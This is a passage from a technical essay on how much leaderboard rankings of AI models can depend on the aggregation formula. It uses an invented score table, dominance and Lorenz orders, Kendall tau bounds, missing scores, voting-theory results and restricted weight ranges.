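| B | 66 | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 65 | 98 |
| D | 35 | 74 | 75 | 95 |
| E | 30 | 38 | 45 | 94 |

If X's sorted row dominates Y's, every admissible formula ranks X ahead of Y, because symmetry means sorting a row doesn't change its aggregate, and monotonicity puts the sorted X ahead of the sorted Y. If Y has the higher k-th worst score for some k, adding a very small multiple of the mean to the k-th worst score gives a formula that ranks Y ahead. This formula is admissible because it is symmetric and strictly monotonic.

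This adds only one pair, D above E. E leads D in maths by 38 to 35, so D does not dominate E. But a symmetric formula cannot give maths a special weight, and D is ahead at every position in the sorted rows.

A and D remain unranked because D has the higher second-worst score. A formula that counts the tasks on which a model scores at least 72 gives D three and A two. This formula could suit a reader who needs a model to meet a minimum standard on as many tasks as possible. Replacing the sharp cut-off with a steep S-shaped curve makes it continuous, strictly monotonic and separable, so requiring continuity and separability as well would still leave A and D unranked.

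### Adding preference for balance: running totals

The third test also sorts the scores, but compares running totals. Let Sₖ(x) be the sum of model X's k lowest scores. X ranks above Y in the generalised Lorenz order if Sₖ(x) ≥ Sₖ(y) for every k from 1 to m, with at least one strict inequality.

| Model | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 130 | 210 | 307 |
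| B | 66 | 136 | 208 | 304 |
| C | 50 | 110 | 175 | 273 |
| D | 35 | 109 | 184 | 279 |
| E | 30 | 68 | 113 | 207 |

A ranks ahead of D in every column, although D has the higher science score. Every admissible score must also rank A higher, because moving four points from D's science score to its maths score does not lower D's aggregate, by preference for balance. The move changes D's row to 75, 39, 70 and 95. A's row of 80, 60, 70 and 97 dominates this new row, so monotonicity puts A ahead of it, and therefore ahead of the original D.

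The same argument ranks the other pairs that the running totals can order but dominance alone cannot. A dominates C after one point moves from C's reading score to its maths score, and B dominates C after two points move the same way. B dominates D after D's maths score gains five points from coding and eight from science. D dominates E after three points move from E's maths score to its coding score.

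Kostreva and Ogryczak (1999), in *Linear optimization with multiple equitable criteria*, prove the general case for quantities where lower is better. Their proof, adapted to scores, where higher is better, uses a theorem about sorted lists of numbers. If all of X's running totals are at least as high as Y's, a finite series of transfers from higher to lower scores turns Y's row into one that X matches or exceeds at every position after sorting. Each transfer leaves the aggregate the same or higher, and comparing the resulting row with X's requires only monotonicity and symmetry.

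For the converse, suppose that Y has the higher total for some k. Then Sₖ, the sum of the k lowest scores, is itself an admissible score that puts Y ahead, because it is symmetric and continuous and never falls when a score rises or when points move from a higher score to a lower one. For C and D, the lowest score puts C ahead by 50 to 35, but the sum of the lowest three puts D ahead by 184 to 175. For A and B, the lowest score puts B ahead, but the sum of all four puts A ahead.

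Requiring separability would not settle these two pairs either. Ogryczak shows that Sₖ(x) is the largest value that

k × t − Σ max(t − xᵢ, 0)

can take as t varies. It follows that whenever Y has a higher running total than X, there is a cap t for which Y also has the higher sum of capped scores, min(x₁, t) + … + min(xₘ, t). With a cap of 75, D scores 259 and C scores 250. An analyst who narrows the admissible scores further, to power means with p ≤ 1, may find more comparable pairs in some tables, but not in this one, because the arithmetic and harmonic means already disagree about both A and B and C and D.

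The idea comes from research on income inequality. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, trace it to Anthony Atkinson's work of 1970. Atkinson considered ways of dividing a fixed total income and compared their Lorenz curves, which plot the share of income held by the poorest fraction of people. The curves give the same verdict as unanimity among all welfare measures that add up one increasing, strictly concave function of each person's income. (A concave function rises by less and less as income grows.)

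Ordinary Lorenz curves can fail to show an improvement when total incomes differ. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, give the example of five people with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. Raising the middle income to 11 harms nobody, but it reduces the poorest person's share from 6.7% to 6.4%, and the two Lorenz curves cross. The generalised version, which Anthony Shorrocks published in 1983, uses running totals of income divided by the number of people, so the rise counts as an improvement.

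The last point on a generalised Lorenz curve is the mean, so a model can never rank above one with a higher mean. It also can't rank above one with a higher worst score. With two tasks, these two checks are the whole test. In the invented table, they identify both open pairs, since B and C have the higher worst scores but A and D have the higher means.

The order can also be described using weighted sums of each model's scores. The worst score gets weight w₁, the second-worst w₂ and so on, with weights that never increase from the worst score to the best. X is above Y in the generalised Lorenz order exactly when no such weights put Y ahead. *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* (2011) proves that these weighted sums give the same order as adding up increasing concave functions of the scores.

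Weights attached to named tasks cannot reproduce this order. In a revised version of *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) show that if an order is based on agreement among weighted means, a row of scores that ranks above another must still do so after both are averaged with the same third row. A preference for balance breaks this rule. It ranks scores of 50 and 50 above 40 and 60, but averaging each row with 90 and 10 gives 70 and 30 for the first and 65 and 35 for the second, so the second is now more balanced and ranks higher.

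### The ten pairs

The table below shows which model each test puts ahead.

| Pair | Dominance | Sorted scores | Generalised Lorenz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | open | open | open |
| A and C | open | open | A |
| A and D | open | open | A |
| A and E | A | A | A |
| B and C | open | open | B |
| B and D | open | open | B |
| B and E | B | B | B |
| C and D | open | open | open |
| C and E | C | C | C |
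| D and E | open | D | D |
| Comparable pairs | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The comparable share p rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and then to 0.8, which is high enough to make the bound of 2p − 1 on Kendall tau informative. Most of the increase comes from preference for balance. A reader who rejects that axiom, such as the developer who sends each request to a specialist model, therefore has only three or four decided pairs.

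Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast among real language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They used first- and second-order stochastic dominance, the statistical versions of the sorted-score and Lorenz tests. They merged eight automatic metrics into one number for each of about 5,000 outputs and compared models by the distribution of those numbers, so their lists contain outputs instead of tasks. Comparing the sorted values gave no clear order, but averages of the lowest values separated the models better. One model, Flan-T5, came close to last on both dominance measures but sixth by mean win rate, which ignores how badly a model fails. The researchers then measured how far each pair of models departed from dominance and used the results to produce a complete ranking instead of keeping the partial order.

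### Which tests survive a change of units

Dominance depends only on which model scores higher on each task. Any strictly increasing rescaling, such as doubling the scores, taking their logarithms or replacing them with ranks, preserves that order, and each task can be rescaled differently. Foster and colleagues conclude that dominance suits variables whose values have a meaningful order but no common unit. An analyst can therefore apply it to a table that mixes Elo ratings with percentages without choosing how to convert between them.

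The other two tests compare scores from different tasks, so they need common units. Suppose the maths test in the invented table were marked out of 200. D's sorted scores would become 70, 74, 75 and 95, and E's would become 30, 45, 76 and 94. E's third-worst score would then be one point higher than D's, so the sorted-score test would no longer rank D and E. It would, however, now rank A above D. The Lorenz order would no longer rank B above D, because D's worst score would rise to 70 while B's stayed at 66.

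Transforming every task's scores in the same way affects the tests less. The sorted-score test gives the same result after any increasing transformation applied to all tasks. Kostreva and Ogryczak show that the Lorenz test gives the same result after a common linear rescaling, such as converting percentages to fractions, but a nonlinear transformation can change it. If the analyst takes logarithms first, comparing running totals is equivalent to comparing running products of the original scores. The three lowest scores multiply to 195,000 for C and 194,250 for D, and C is also ahead in the other three products, so the test now ranks C above D. It can now rank C and D because it relies on a stronger axiom. Preference for balance between logarithms excludes the arithmetic mean, which ranked D above C.

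Scores in a benchmark suite may also have meaningful units on some tasks and only order the models on others. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) develops a test for this case that uses any partial information the analyst has about the units. The test typically ranks more pairs of models than task-by-task dominance does, but leaves a pair unranked when the evidence is insufficient.

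### Computing the order

All three tests use the same procedure:

1. For the sorted-score test, sort each row from worst to best. For the Lorenz test, also replace each sorted row with its running totals. For dominance, leave the rows as they are.
2. For each pair of models, go through the m positions and note which model leads at each. Stop as soon as both have led somewhere, and record the pair as open.
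3. If only one model has led, record it as the higher. If neither has, record a tie.

With n models and m tasks, sorting each model's scores takes O(nm log m) time and comparing every pair of models takes at most m × n(n − 1)/2 steps, so the total running time is O(nm log m + n²m). *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a leaderboard for search models, covers 55 models and 551 tasks. This gives 1,485 pairs and at most 818,235 comparisons, which an ordinary laptop can finish in well under a second.

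*Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2026) gives the usual definition of a partial order, under which two different items cannot each rank at least as high as the other. Tied models break this rule. For example, a model with scores of 60 and 80 ties with a model with scores of 80 and 60 under every symmetric formula. The analyst can merge tied models into one entry before treating the result as a partial order.

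A Hasse diagram shows the result by drawing a line between two models only when no third model lies between them. For the Lorenz order on the invented table, A and B are side by side at the top, C and D are side by side below them, and E is at the bottom. The diagram has six lines, from A and B to each of C and D, and from C and D to E. It omits lines from A and B to E because those comparisons follow from the others. All three tests treat the scores as exact, so even a lead smaller than the sampling error can determine how two models are ordered.

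### Missing scores

Public score tables are mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. Popular models and popular benchmarks have far more results, so the gaps are not random. When they kept only models with at least 20 scores and benchmarks with at least 12, the remaining table of 41 models and 69 benchmarks was still only 47.8% full.

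Comparing each pair of models on the tasks they share can produce a cycle. The table below keeps two scores each for models A, B and D from the invented table.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | – |
| B | – | 72 | 66 |
| D | 75 | – | 74 |

A beats D on coding, D beats B on science, and B beats A on maths. Each pair shares only one task. No complete ranking agrees with all three results. *Skyline Query Processing for Incomplete Data* (Khalefa, Mokbel and Levandoski, 2008) studies dominance in databases with missing values like these. As *A Survey of Skyline Query Processing* (2017) explains, a cycle can leave every item dominated by some other item, so a search for undominated items returns nothing.

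A safer method replaces each missing score with the full range of values it could take. *Dominance-based Rough Set Approach, basic ideas and main trends* (2022) describes this for decision problems with imprecise data. X then ranks above Y only if it passes the test even when X's missing scores take their lowest possible values and Y's take their highest. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls the task-by-task version strong dominance and proves that it is transitive. If X's worst case is at least as good as Y's best, and Y's worst is at least as good as Z's best, then X's worst is at least as good as Z's best, so cycles are impossible. The same reasoning works for sorted scores and running totals, because raising a score never lowers either.

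The number of comparable pairs lost to a missing score depends on the test and on which score is missing. If A's reading score is missing and could be anything from 0 to 100, the Lorenz order loses all three pairs that A had won, because A would not win them with a score of 0. That reduces the number of comparable pairs from eight to five. If E's reading score is missing instead, the Lorenz order keeps all eight, because E would still be last with a score of 100. Dominance would lose all three of its pairs, because E could have scored 100 in reading and none of the other models did.

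Assuming a narrower range for a missing score preserves more comparisons between models. If the analyst has good reason to believe that A's reading score is at least 90, the Lorenz order recovers all eight pairs, but the result is only as reliable as that belief. With the full range, dominance is almost useless on sparse tables, because a model with a missing score can dominate only rivals that scored zero on that task.

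Some leaderboards, such as *HAKARI-Bench*, rank only models with a score on every task in the selected set. This keeps the comparisons consistent but excludes any model that could not complete one of the tasks. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) keeps models with missing scores. For each task, it considers every way to insert the missing models into the known order, then combines the results with a Borda count. The resulting full ranking averages over these possibilities, so one model can finish ahead of another even though some of those possibilities put it behind.

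Another option is to predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this with a method that describes each model by two underlying numbers. When they tested it on scores they had hidden, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points. Filling the gaps this way probably makes too many pairs of models comparable, because a two-number description smooths out the unusual strengths that make models incomparable. The method also gives a 90% prediction interval for each score, which an analyst could use in place of the full range. The resulting order would still have no cycles, but it would no longer be certain, since about one interval in ten should miss the true score.

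## Bounding how far two admissible rankings can differ

Two admissible rankings put every comparable pair in the same order, so they can disagree only about the incomparable pairs. If there are N pairs in all, (1 − p)N of them are incomparable. The Kendall tau distance between the two rankings is therefore at most (1 − p)N, which gives

τ ≥ 1 − 2(1 − p)N/N = 2p − 1.

Tymoshenko and Nagel (2025) prove the limit on the distance in *Metrics on Permutation Families Defined by a Restriction Graph*. They study permutations in general and do not mention leaderboards, but their proof assumes only that both rankings respect the same partial order, so it applies here unchanged.

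For the invented table, the three sets of axioms give these bounds:

| Axioms | Comparable pairs | p | Bound on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Monotonicity and symmetry | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Monotonicity, symmetry and preference for balance | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The bound is positive only when more than half of the pairs are comparable. Guaranteeing a τ of at least 0.9 between any two rankings requires at least 95% of the pairs to be comparable.

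The formula for τ assumes rankings without ties, but the weak forms of the axioms allow a score to tie two models in a comparable pair. The analyst has to break such a tie in the direction of the partial order, because breaking it the other way would create a disagreement that the bound does not count.

### Rankings that reach the bound

In the invented table, admissible rankings reach the bound under all three sets of axioms. With preference for balance, the arithmetic and harmonic means reach it because they disagree on both incomparable pairs, which gives a τ of 0.6.

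With monotonicity and symmetry, one pair of rankings that reaches the bound orders the models by different scores. Ranking them by their best score gives C, A, B, D, E. Ranking them by their second-worst score, with the worst score as a tie-break, gives D, B, A, C, E. The first four models appear in opposite orders, so the rankings disagree on six pairs and τ = −0.2.

If monotonicity is the only requirement, one ranking can use just the science score, which gives D, A, B, C, E. The other can use a points system in which a model earns three points for scoring at least 36 in maths, another point for at least 70 in maths, and two points for at least 98 in reading. C then has five points, B four, A and E three each, and D none. Adding a thousandth of each model's mean score puts A ahead of E, so the ranking is C, B, A, E, D. The two rankings disagree on all seven incomparable pairs, giving τ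 = −0.4.

This points formula is contrived, but it is separable, and replacing its jumps with steep slopes would make it continuous without changing the ranking. Adding separability and continuity as axioms would therefore not rule out a disagreement this large.

A general construction shows that some monotonic score produces every linear extension of the dominance order, provided that no two models have identical rows. Take any linear extension and give its models n points for first place, n − 1 for second, and so on down to 1. For any possible row of scores x, find the models that x matches or exceeds on every task, and let h(x) be the highest number of points among them, or 0 if there are none. Then define

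f(x) = h(x) + ε × mean(x),

where ε is small enough to keep the second term below 1. For percentages, 0.001 will do.

Raising a score always raises the mean and can only add to the list of models that x matches or exceeds, so h never falls and f is strictly monotonic. Any model X in the table matches itself and dominates every other model that it matches or exceeds, so the linear extension places those other models below X. Therefore h(x) is X's own number of points. Different models are at least one point apart, and the second term is too small to reverse their order, so f ranks the models exactly as the linear extension does.

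The same result holds for monotonicity with symmetry if sorted rows replace the original ones, and for the generalised Lorenz order if running totals replace them. Models that tie under those tests must share an entry. Requiring continuity does not help either, because the analyst can award the points for matching a model gradually as a row closes the last small gap to that model's scores. If this gap is narrower than any nonzero difference in the table, the models' own values of h stay the same.

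Under each of these three sets of axioms, the worst-case τ is therefore the lowest τ between any two linear extensions of the partial order. It equals 2p − 1 only if some two linear extensions order every incomparable pair oppositely.

### When two rankings cannot reverse every pair

The dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings that all agree on exactly the pairs the partial order decides. Tymoshenko and Nagel prove that two linear extensions (complete rankings consistent with the partial order) can order every incomparable pair in opposite ways if and only if the dimension is at most 2. If two linear extensions do this, they agree only on the comparable pairs, so they define the partial order. Conversely, if two rankings define the partial order, they must disagree on every pair it leaves open.

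Six models and three tests are enough to produce a higher dimension. Suppose the tests are coding, maths and science. Three specialists each score 80 on a different test and 50 on the other two, while three all-rounders each score 50 on a different test and 80 on the other two. Each all-rounder dominates the specialists in its two strong subjects, so six of the 15 pairs are comparable. This gives p = 0.4 and a bound of −0.2.

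To reach that bound, two rankings would have to disagree on all nine incomparable pairs. Three of these pairs consist of an all-rounder and the specialist in its weak subject. Each specialist would be ahead in one of the two rankings, so one ranking would have the specialist ahead in at least two of the three pairs. Suppose it puts the coding specialist above the all-rounder weak in coding, and the maths specialist above the all-rounder weak in maths. The all-rounder weak in coding dominates the maths specialist, and the all-rounder weak in maths dominates the coding specialist, so the four models would form a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking.

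*Weak Dominance Drawings and Linear Extension Diameter* (Kornaropoulos and Tollis, 2011) shows that two rankings can reverse at most eight of the nine incomparable pairs in this order, so the worst-case tau is 1 − 16/15, or about −0.07. *Linear Extension Diameter of Downset Lattices of 2-Dimensional Posets* (Felsner and Massow, 2009) gives another six-item example, in which two rankings can reverse at most six of the seven incomparable pairs. The bound on tau there is 0.07, and the worst-case tau is 0.2.

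The linear extension diameter is the largest possible distance between two linear extensions. In *Diametral Pairs of Linear Extensions*, Brightwell and Massow (2008) prove that deciding whether this diameter is at least a given number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for partial orders of width 3, where the width is the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable models. It splits the models into three fully ordered chains and builds up the answer from smaller parts of the order.

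The bound is exact when the partial order has dimension at most 2, as every order of width 2 does. The Lorenz order on the invented table has width 2. The dominance order has width 4, because A, B, C and D are mutually incomparable, but its dimension is also 2. A program can quickly check whether a partial order has dimension at most 2, even though finding the dimension in general is NP-complete, so an analyst can often learn that the bound is exact without computing the diameter.

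When the dimension is higher, the number of tasks limits how loose the bound can be. *The Reversal Ratio of a Poset* (Brightwell and Keller, 2011) considers d rankings that together define a partial order of dimension d. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of rankings, and at least d − 1 of them put any given incomparable pair of models in opposite orders, because the d rankings don't all agree on that pair's order. On average, two of the rankings therefore reverse at least 2/d of the incomparable pairs, so some two rankings must reverse at least that share.

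All three partial orders compare models at m positions, where m is the number of tasks, so their dimension is at most m. It follows that

2p − 1 ≤ worst-case tau ≤ 1 − 4(1 − p)/m.

With two tasks, the two sides are equal. With ten tasks and p = 0.5, they are 0 and 0.8, which leaves much undecided.

The bound can be very loose in a large table. Felsner and Massow calculate the exact diameter for an order that corresponds to m pass-or-fail tasks with one model for every possible combination of passes. The two most different rankings disagree on

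2^(2m−2) − (m + 1) × 2^(m−2)

pairs. With ten tasks there are 1,024 models and 523,776 pairs, of which only 58,025 are comparable. The bound is −0.78, but the largest distance is 259,328, so the worst-case tau is about 0.01. To produce the two most different rankings, put the tasks in order of priority and let the most important task on which two models differ decide between them, then do the same with the priorities reversed. Weighted means whose weights double from each task to the next give the same two rankings.

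Brightwell and Keller prove that no fixed share of the incomparable pairs can always be reversed. They construct orders in which at least eight-ninths of the pairs are incomparable, yet the share of those pairs that two rankings can reverse falls towards zero as the orders grow. For these orders, the bound stays below −0.77 while the worst-case tau approaches 1. This matters more for the theory than for leaderboards, because their limit on the reversible share only drops below 100% for orders with hundreds of billions of items. With three tasks, two rankings can always reverse at least two-thirds of the incomparable pairs.

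### Why weighted means may disagree less

Weighted means leave the same pairs incomparable as all monotonic scores do, so the bound for the invented table is still −0.4, but no two weighted means reach it. Foster and colleagues' first theorem shows that for any single incomparable pair, some choice of weights reverses its order. It does not show that two sets of weights can put all such pairs in opposite orders at once.

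The lowest τ between the rankings from two weighted means is −0.2. Science alone gives the order D, A, B, C, E, while weights of 0.08 on maths and 0.92 on reading give C, B, A, D, E. These rankings order six pairs differently, but both place D above E.

To reverse that seventh pair as well, one ranking would have to put E above D. A, B and C would then also be above D, because they dominate E, so the other ranking would have to put D above all four. One of the two rankings would also have to put C above A. The following conditions show why this is impossible:

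- C leads A only in reading, by one point. C can be above A only if the weight on reading is more than ten times the weight on maths and more than five times the weight on science.
- E leads D only in maths, by three points, and D leads by one point in reading. E can be above D only if the weight on reading is less than three times the weight on maths.
- D leads A only in science, by four points, and A leads by two points in reading. D can be above A only if the weight on reading is less than twice the weight on science.

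The ranking with E above D therefore cannot have C above A, and neither can the ranking with D first.

The agreement that remains comes entirely from E. If the analyst removes E from the table, the same two sets of weights give the rankings (D, A, B, C) and (C, B, A, D), which are opposites, so τ = −1. Under the Lorenz order, removing E lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.33. Keeping old, weak models on a leaderboard raises p in the same way, but it doesn't help order the strong models that most readers want to compare.

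### Estimating the bound from agreement between tasks

Foster and colleagues prove two theorems that relate p under dominance to the Kendall tau between an index's components, which correspond to tasks on a leaderboard. Both assume that no two items tie on any component.

Theorem 6 covers two tasks. A pair of models is comparable exactly when both tasks put it in the same order, and therefore

p = (τ + 1)/2,

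where τ measures the agreement between the two tasks' rankings. Rearranging gives τ = 2p − 1, so ranking by one task and then by the other already reaches the bound.

Theorem 7 covers any number of tasks. A comparable pair must appear in the same order on all of them, so the number of comparable pairs cannot exceed the number on which any two given tasks agree. If τ_min is the lowest Kendall tau between any two tasks, then

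p ≤ (τ_min + 1)/2.

This is the same as 2p − 1 ≤ τ_min. A single task's score is also a weighted mean, with all the weight on that task, so for weighted means the worst-case tau lies between 2p − 1 and τ_min. In the invented table, 2p − 1 is −0.4, the worst-case tau is −0.2, and τ_min is 0, which is the agreement between science and maths and also between science and reading. The worst-case tau is below τ_min because one of the extreme rankings combines maths and reading.

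Foster and colleagues calculated p for several published indices of countries. The table below converts each share into a bound and adds the lowest agreement between components.

| Index | Countries | Components | p | 2p − 1 | Lowest τ between components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 1998 | 177 | 3 | 73.2% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 177 | 3 | 69.8% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
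| Environmental Performance Index, two components | 149 | 2 | 47.4% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 157 | 10 | 6.5% | −0.87 | −0.34 |
| Environmental Performance Index, six components | 149 | 6 | 4.2% | −0.92 | −0.15 |
| Environmental Performance Index, ten components | 149 | 10 | 1.5% | −0.97 | −0.24 |

For the 2004 Human Development Index, the worst-case τ between two weighted means is between 0.40 and 0.55, so the rankings stay positively correlated whatever weights are chosen. For the economic freedom index, the lower bound of −0.87 may be far too pessimistic, but some rankings do disagree, since two of the ten components rank the countries with a τ of −0.34 between them.

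The three versions of the environmental index use the same data and differ only in how finely they divide it. Going from two components to ten cuts p from 47.4% to 1.5%, because a country has to match or beat its rival on ten measures instead of two. A benchmark suite with many tasks could easily have a similar problem under plain dominance.

Two rankings can also disagree at the top even when the bound for the full list is good. Among the ten highest-ranked countries in the 2004 Human Development Index, only four pairs are comparable, so the bound is −0.82. Restricting the weights to values near the published ones would make more pairs comparable, but only for readers who accept that restriction.

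Foster and colleagues use 2p − 1, which they call the coefficient of positive association, to describe how well the components agree. Tymoshenko and Nagel show that this number also limits how much rankings based on those components can disagree.

A similar argument gives a lower limit on p when someone has published the agreement between tasks but not the scores. If every other task agrees with a chosen reference task about a pair of models, the pair is comparable. The share of incomparable pairs is therefore at most the sum of the other tasks' rates of disagreement with the reference. In the 2004 Human Development Index, with income as the reference, τ was 0.66 for health and 0.58 for education, so they disagreed with income on 17% and 21% of pairs. This means p must be at least 62%, and Theorem 7 gives an upper limit of 77.5%. The actual value was 69.8%.

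### Point systems based on the order within each task

Some leaderboards use only the order of the models on each task. Treating each task as a voter, a point system gives a model w₁ points for each first place, w₂ for each second place and so on, and a lower place never earns more points than a higher one. Examples include the Borda count, which matches the mean win rate when there are no ties, and counting only first places.

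The mathematician Donald Saari studied how much the result depends on the choice of points. Saari, in *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, developed a geometric theory of all the rankings that a fixed set of votes can produce. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, states the main result. One set of votes on n candidates can produce as many as

(n − 1) × (n − 1)!

rankings without ties, and no set of votes can produce more. This is a share (n − 1)/n of all possible rankings. For ten candidates it comes to 3,265,920 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. With four or more candidates, some sets of votes can put each candidate in every place from first to last, depending on the points.

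In one of Saari's examples, 11 voters rank three candidates. Applied to a leaderboard, the voters become 11 tasks and the candidates become models X, Y and Z:

| Tasks | Order |
|---|---|
| 3 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | X, Z, Y |
| 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, Y, X |

Counting first places gives X five, Z four and Y two. Counting places in the top two reverses the order, with Y at nine, Z at eight and X at five. The Borda count gives Z 12 points, Y 11 and X 10. Each model can therefore finish first on the same task results.

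These are extreme results, and a particular table may allow far fewer rankings. The formula for the bound still applies once the analyst has found which pairs every point system orders the same way. *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Anderson, Camara and Pike, 2019) gives an elementary proof of Saari's limit and an easy way to find these pairs. It shows that every point system is equivalent to a weighted sum of the number of times a candidate finishes first, in the top two, in the top three, and so on. One candidate therefore ranks at least as high as another under all point systems if it does at least as well on each of these counts.

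Anderson and colleagues illustrate their method with 38 votes on four candidates. The running counts are:

| Candidate | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 38 |
| 4 | 17 | 17 | 25 |

Candidates 2 and 4 each beat candidate 1 on all three counts, and the other four pairs are incomparable, so p = 1/3 and the bound is −1/3. The Borda count ranks the candidates 3, 2, 4, 1, while counting first places ranks them 4, 2, 1, 3, so candidate 3 falls from first to last. The two rankings disagree on all four incomparable pairs, so τ is exactly −1/3.

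Saari also reports that in a close three-candidate election, where many voters choose independently and all six orders are equally likely, changing the points changes the ranking with a probability of 0.69. This figure is not an estimate for leaderboards, because benchmarks probably break the independence assumption: a model that does well on one coding task will usually do well on another.

### Worst-case and typical disagreement

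The worst-case tau describes the two most different admissible rankings, but most pairs of rankings are closer together. To measure the typical distance, suppose an analyst draws two linear extensions independently, with every linear extension equally likely. Let q be the share of linear extensions that put X above Y. The two draws disagree about this pair with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one-half. On average, they therefore disagree on at most half of the incomparable pairs, and

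average τ ≥ 1 − (1 − p) = p.

So while p = 0.7 guarantees only that τ is at least 0.4, the average over random linear extensions is at least 0.7. In the invented table, the worst and average values are:

| Partial order | Linear extensions | Worst-case tau | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 30 | −0.4 | 0.35 |
| Sorted scores | 24 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Generalised Lorenz | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average for dominance is a little higher than p because the linear extensions split unevenly on some incomparable pairs. For example, D is above E in 24 of the 30 extensions, since E has to be below A, B and C.

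This average assumes that rankings are drawn at random, but people do not choose formulas that way, so it does not predict how much two real leaderboards will differ. Two operators who both choose some kind of mean may agree much more closely. The worst case is relevant when an operator who wants a particular model to win looks for a formula that favours it.

The number of possible rankings is a poor substitute for either measure. McDiarmid, Penman and Iliopoulos (2016), in *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders*, point out that an order with more comparable pairs can have more linear extensions. They compare two orders on six items. One is two separate chains of three items, with six comparable pairs and 20 linear extensions. The other has one item at the top, one at the bottom and four mutually incomparable items between them, with nine comparable pairs and 24 linear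 extensions. The worst-case τ is −0.2 for the two chains and 0.2 for the other order, but the average τ is about 0.6 for both.

The gap in the number of rankings grows quickly with the number of models. If 20 models form two separate chains of ten, 90 of the 190 pairs are comparable and there are 184,756 linear extensions. If ten of the models all rank above the other ten, with no comparisons within either group, 100 pairs are comparable and there are about 13 trillion linear extensions. The second order has slightly more comparable pairs but allows about 70 million times as many rankings.

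Counting linear extensions exactly is usually impractical for a large table, but an analyst can estimate the average τ by sampling them. The sampler starts with any linear extension, repeatedly picks two neighbouring models at random, and swaps them half of the time if they are incomparable. After enough steps, every linear extension is almost equally likely to be the current one. The τ between any two rankings found this way is also an upper limit on the worst-case τ for all admissible scores, while 2p − 1 is the lower limit.

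## Testing a smaller range of weights

Under monotonicity alone, models A and C in the invented table are incomparable only because C can overtake A when almost all the weight is on reading. An operator could fairly object that nobody would publish a leaderboard with those weights. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, raise the same objection about country rankings. A component with all the weight decides the whole ranking, which defeats the purpose of combining several.

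An analyst can answer the objection by allowing only weighted means whose weights fall within a limited range. The comparable pairs still form a partial order, because if X stays ahead of Y and Y stays ahead of Z throughout the range, X also stays ahead of Z. The bound of 2p − 1 on Kendall tau therefore still holds. The methods below come from work on countries and universities, so applying them to AI models is an extrapolation.

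### Shrinking the range towards the published weights

Foster and colleagues start from the published weights w and a number r between 0 and 1. They allow every set of weights of the form

(1 − r)w + rv,

where v is any set of weights at all. With r = 0, only the published weights remain, and with r = 1, every possible set of weights is allowed. If four tasks have equal weights and r = 0.25, a task's weight can fall to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, when v gives it nothing, or rise to 0.4375, when v gives it everything.

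This range contains infinitely many sets of weights, but the analyst needs to check only its corners. There is one corner for each task j, where v puts all its weight on that task. Model X's score there is

(1 − r) × (X's score under the published weights) + r × xⱼ.

By Theorem 2 in the paper, if X leads Y under the published weights, no weights in the range reverse their order if and only if X scores at least as high as Y at every corner. Any set of weights in the range is an average of the corners, so X's lead there is the same average of its leads at the corners, which cannot be negative if none of those leads is negative.

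At r = 0.25, B and D are comparable. D scores higher than B in coding and science, so it could overtake B only at those corners, but B still leads by 74.5 to 71.1 at the coding corner and by 73.5 to 70.8 at the science corner. A and B are not comparable, because B leads by 75.0 to 72.6 at the maths corner.

### How large a change each pair can withstand

The same calculation gives the largest r at which a pair keeps its order. Let G be X's lead over Y under the published weights, and let L be Y's largest lead over X on any single task. At the corner for that task, X's lead is (1 − r)G − rL. This is zero or more exactly when r is no greater than

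r* = G / (G + L).

If Y leads on no task, r* is 1. Theorem 3 states that X stays ahead or level throughout the range for every r up to r*, and that some weights reverse the order for any larger r. With equal weights, the invented table gives these values:

| Pair | Lead under equal weights | Other model's largest lead on a task | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | 12 (maths) | 0.06 |
| D over C | 1.50 | 15 (maths) | 0.09 |
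| B over D | 6.25 | 8 (science) | 0.44 |
| A over D | 7.00 | 4 (science) | 0.64 |
| B over C | 7.75 | 2 (reading) | 0.79 |
| D over E | 18.00 | 3 (maths) | 0.86 |
| A over C | 8.50 | 1 (reading) | 0.89 |
| A, B and C over E | 16.50 or more | none | 1 |

A loses its lead over B if the weight on maths rises from 25% to just over 29.4% and the other weights shrink equally. D's lead over E is twice A's lead over C, but its r* is slightly lower because E is three points ahead of D in maths, while C is only one point ahead of A in reading.

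Counting the pairs whose r* is at least r gives the comparable share for any range:

| r | Range of each weight | Comparable pairs | Bound on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23.75% to 28.75% | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 18.75% to 43.75% | 8 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% to 62.5% | 7 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 6.25% to 81.25% | 6 of 10 | 0.2 |
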